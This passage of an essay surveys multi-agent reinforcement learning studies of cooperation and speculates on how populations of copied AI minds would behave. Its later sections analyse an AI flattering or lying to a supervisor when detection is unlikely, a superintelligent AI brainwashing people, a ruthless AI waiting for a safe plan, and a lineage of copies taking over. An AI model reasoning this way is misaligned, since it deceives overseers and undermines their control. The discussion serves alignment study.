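In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was going to an apple, so the others could tell from its movements where apples were. In another test, an agent could let a trapped companion out of a box or ignore it and eat apples. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, and ordinary agents never did.

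The agent that opened the box would presumably have been rewarded just as much for influencing its companion in a harmful way, so the act may only look like compassion. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence each other without cooperating. They think influence through messages is safer because the listener can ignore them, and they found that the agents most influenced by messages tended to get more reward. But they warn that this may not hold for one-off meetings, because agents can learn to ignore a liar only if they meet it again.

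### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee and colleagues asked whether the agents in a population should all have the same motives. They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. Each agent had a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others:

U = r − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if the others get everything. w is the weight the agent gives its target. The table shows average results. An equality score of 1 means everyone earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

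| Population | Total, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All aiming for equality (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average target 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

(The Harvest game here was a slightly different version.)

Aiming for equality hardly helped in Cleanup. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so an agent with a 45° target meets it equally well whether everyone earns 1 point or 100. The altruists earned more, but their earnings were very unequal. Since each was trained to favor others' rewards over its own, most worked for the group while a few collected the rewards. Jaques and colleagues got a similar result when they trained agents to value the whole group's reward. In Cleanup, every group that earned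 more than 20 points included at least one agent that earned nothing or lost points.

If someone makes a thousand copies of one very kind AI, and every copy prefers to let the others go first, the copies may need a rule for taking turns.

McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps, but their evidence is mixed. They tested no uniform population with a 75° target, so the mixed population in the last row may have done well in Cleanup because its agents were slightly less altruistic, not because they differed from one another. At an average of 45°, mixed populations earned only 6 points in Cleanup, compared with 1 for uniform ones. The amount of variety had a statistically significant effect in Harvest, where it helped altruistic populations most, but not in Cleanup.

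A later paper on the same kind of agent, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), points out that agents that can't adapt to unfamiliar partners may miss chances to cooperate. An AI that had only worked with copies of itself might have this problem.

In *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents consider how much each agent contributed to the current state of the world as well as how much it earned. They collected more reward than agents with either of the earlier motives, inequity aversion or the influence reward, but were only slightly more cooperative.

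*Fairness over Equality* (2026) modifies inequity aversion and McKee's targets for agents in unequal positions. This matters for digital minds because an AI that runs ten times as fast as another may earn ten times as much without cheating anyone. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others with fairness. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims for cooperation between agents that can't see each other's rewards. AIs from rival companies would probably be in that position.

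### Four populations

These experiments and the model suggest how populations with different drives might behave. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column gives the best choice in a single game.

| Population | Toward whom | a | b | k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | Anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect |
| Curiosity and empathy | Anyone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | Cooperate |
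| Full human set | Friends | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | The opposite of the other's choice |
| Full human set | Enemies | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.55 | Defect |
| Loyalty to copies only | Copies | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Loyalty to copies only | Anyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect |

Minds driven only by curiosity would fight over computers, laboratories and anything that an experiment uses up. One might also interfere with another's work just to see what happened. They would have little reason to fight over discoveries, since one mind can tell another what it has learned and still know it, and minds that met often could still trade results.

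Copying would make trade less useful at first. Two new copies know the same things, so neither has anything to tell the other, and both want to run the same experiments next. They would do better to divide the work, but they would compete for the most interesting part, and being copies would not make them care about each other.

Minds with both curiosity and empathy would cooperate even if they met only once, as long as they could recognise each other's needs. The empathy has to be part of their reward, as in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They might still disagree about who needed help most, or one might stop an experiment that another valued if the experiment seemed painful.

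The main weakness of empathetic minds is that others can exploit them. Suppose 1% of the population becomes selfish, minds meet at random, and each makes copies in proportion to its points. At first, the selfish minds average 4.96 points and the empathetic ones 2.97. After nine rounds of copying, the selfish minds are the majority. The guilty agents in Cleanup had much the same problem. Empathetic minds could protect themselves by refusing to deal with exploiters, or by controlling who gets copied.

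Minds with all the human drives would cooperate most with friends and members of their own group. They would fight over rank, insults, unfairness and who belonged to which group. The table makes them look less cooperative than they would be, because it leaves out approval. If a friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 5.4 to such a mind and defecting 5.5, so approval worth just over 0.1 is enough to change its choice. With an enemy, defecting is worth 4 more than cooperating, and the group may also approve of hostility, which would widen the gap.

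These minds would also punish cheats, as the envious agents did in Harvest. This would make them harder to exploit than minds with empathy alone, but punishing could do them a lot of harm and lead to feuds.

The effect of copying would depend on who was copied. Among 100 different people, perhaps five want to be in charge. If an employer made 100 copies of one of those five, all of them would want to be in charge. If it copied someone modest instead, there might be no copy who wanted to lead. A leader could also copy its supporters until they outnumbered its critics, and the critics might then feel ashamed of being in the minority.

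If the minds were loyal only to their own copies, each lineage would cooperate internally and fight the others for computers, energy and the right to make more copies. The lineages would be extreme versions of Hanson's clans. Indifference to outsiders, even without hatred, would be enough to make members defect.

Copying would favour whichever lineage was already largest. If minds meet at random, a member of a lineage that makes up a share p of the population averages 1 + 2p points. A member would average 2.2 points in a lineage with 60% of the population and 1.2 in one with 10%. If minds with more points are copied more, the larger lineage will grow faster and may take over.

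A victorious lineage could still split. Suppose loyalty, a, depends on similarity and is 1 for an exact copy and 0.6 for one that has changed a lot. Even without rivalry, 0.6 is too low for either to cooperate regardless of what the other does. The lineage might prevent a split by forbidding its members to change, but this would also stop them from learning much.

Of the four mixtures, curiosity and empathy seems the best for humans, if someone prevents selfish minds from multiplying. Loyalty to copies seems the worst, because the copies would cooperate very well with each other and people would always be outsiders. The full human set is harder to judge. It has controlled cheating among people, but people have roughly similar abilities and can't copy themselves.

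### Approval and shame between unequal minds

The desire for approval may restrain people partly because other people can catch them. In the earlier example of an AI that might flatter its supervisor, this desire alone favoured honesty only if she had more than a 50% chance of discovering the lie. If the AI is so much cleverer that the chance falls to 1%, flattery is worth 2.9 units and honesty −2. Pride in honesty would then have to be worth more than 4.9 to keep the AI honest. Pride worth more than 5 would keep it honest however powerful it became, as long as the pride lasted.

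In 2026, Byrnes argued both sides of this question in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that the drive for approval produces cooperation only among those with similar power. In the pessimist's example, Byrnes imagines being caught and feeling ashamed when he is tempted to lie. A superintelligent AI could make plans in which getting caught was practically inconceivable, so this thought would not deter it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it more.

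The optimist replies that pride can also depend on an imaginary audience, such as a cartoon character, which nobody can brainwash. The optimist also notes that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, but will openly disagree with someone who will think less of him for it. If he were only trying to protect his reputation, he would do the reverse.

The pessimist answers that this kind of pride may need occasional support from real life, since people often become unstable or behave badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist responds that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if human pride does need support, engineers might be able to adjust whatever causes this in an AI, but the pessimist doubts it.

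Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI develops them in the right way. He also warns against confusing kindness with fear of getting caught, because a ruthless AI that feared being caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

The optimist makes a good case that pride differs from fear of exposure, but a weaker case that pride would last. The evidence from Byrnes is one person's account of his own honesty, and he has never been powerful enough to lie without risk. Lee is only one example, and even he had to deal with rivals, voters and foreign governments.

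An AI that is too proud to cheat never learns from experience that it could get away with cheating, which could partly protect its pride from eroding. This protection is weaker in a population of copies. If one copy cheats undetected, it can tell the others, and they may then find cheating more tempting.

A population might also restrain its members in a way that people couldn't restrain a single powerful AI, because each AI would have equals who could catch it misbehaving and whose opinion mattered to it. But this would protect people only if those equals disapproved of mistreating people. If they admired whoever got the most out of humans, an AI could be proud of cheating humans even if it was always honest with its equals.
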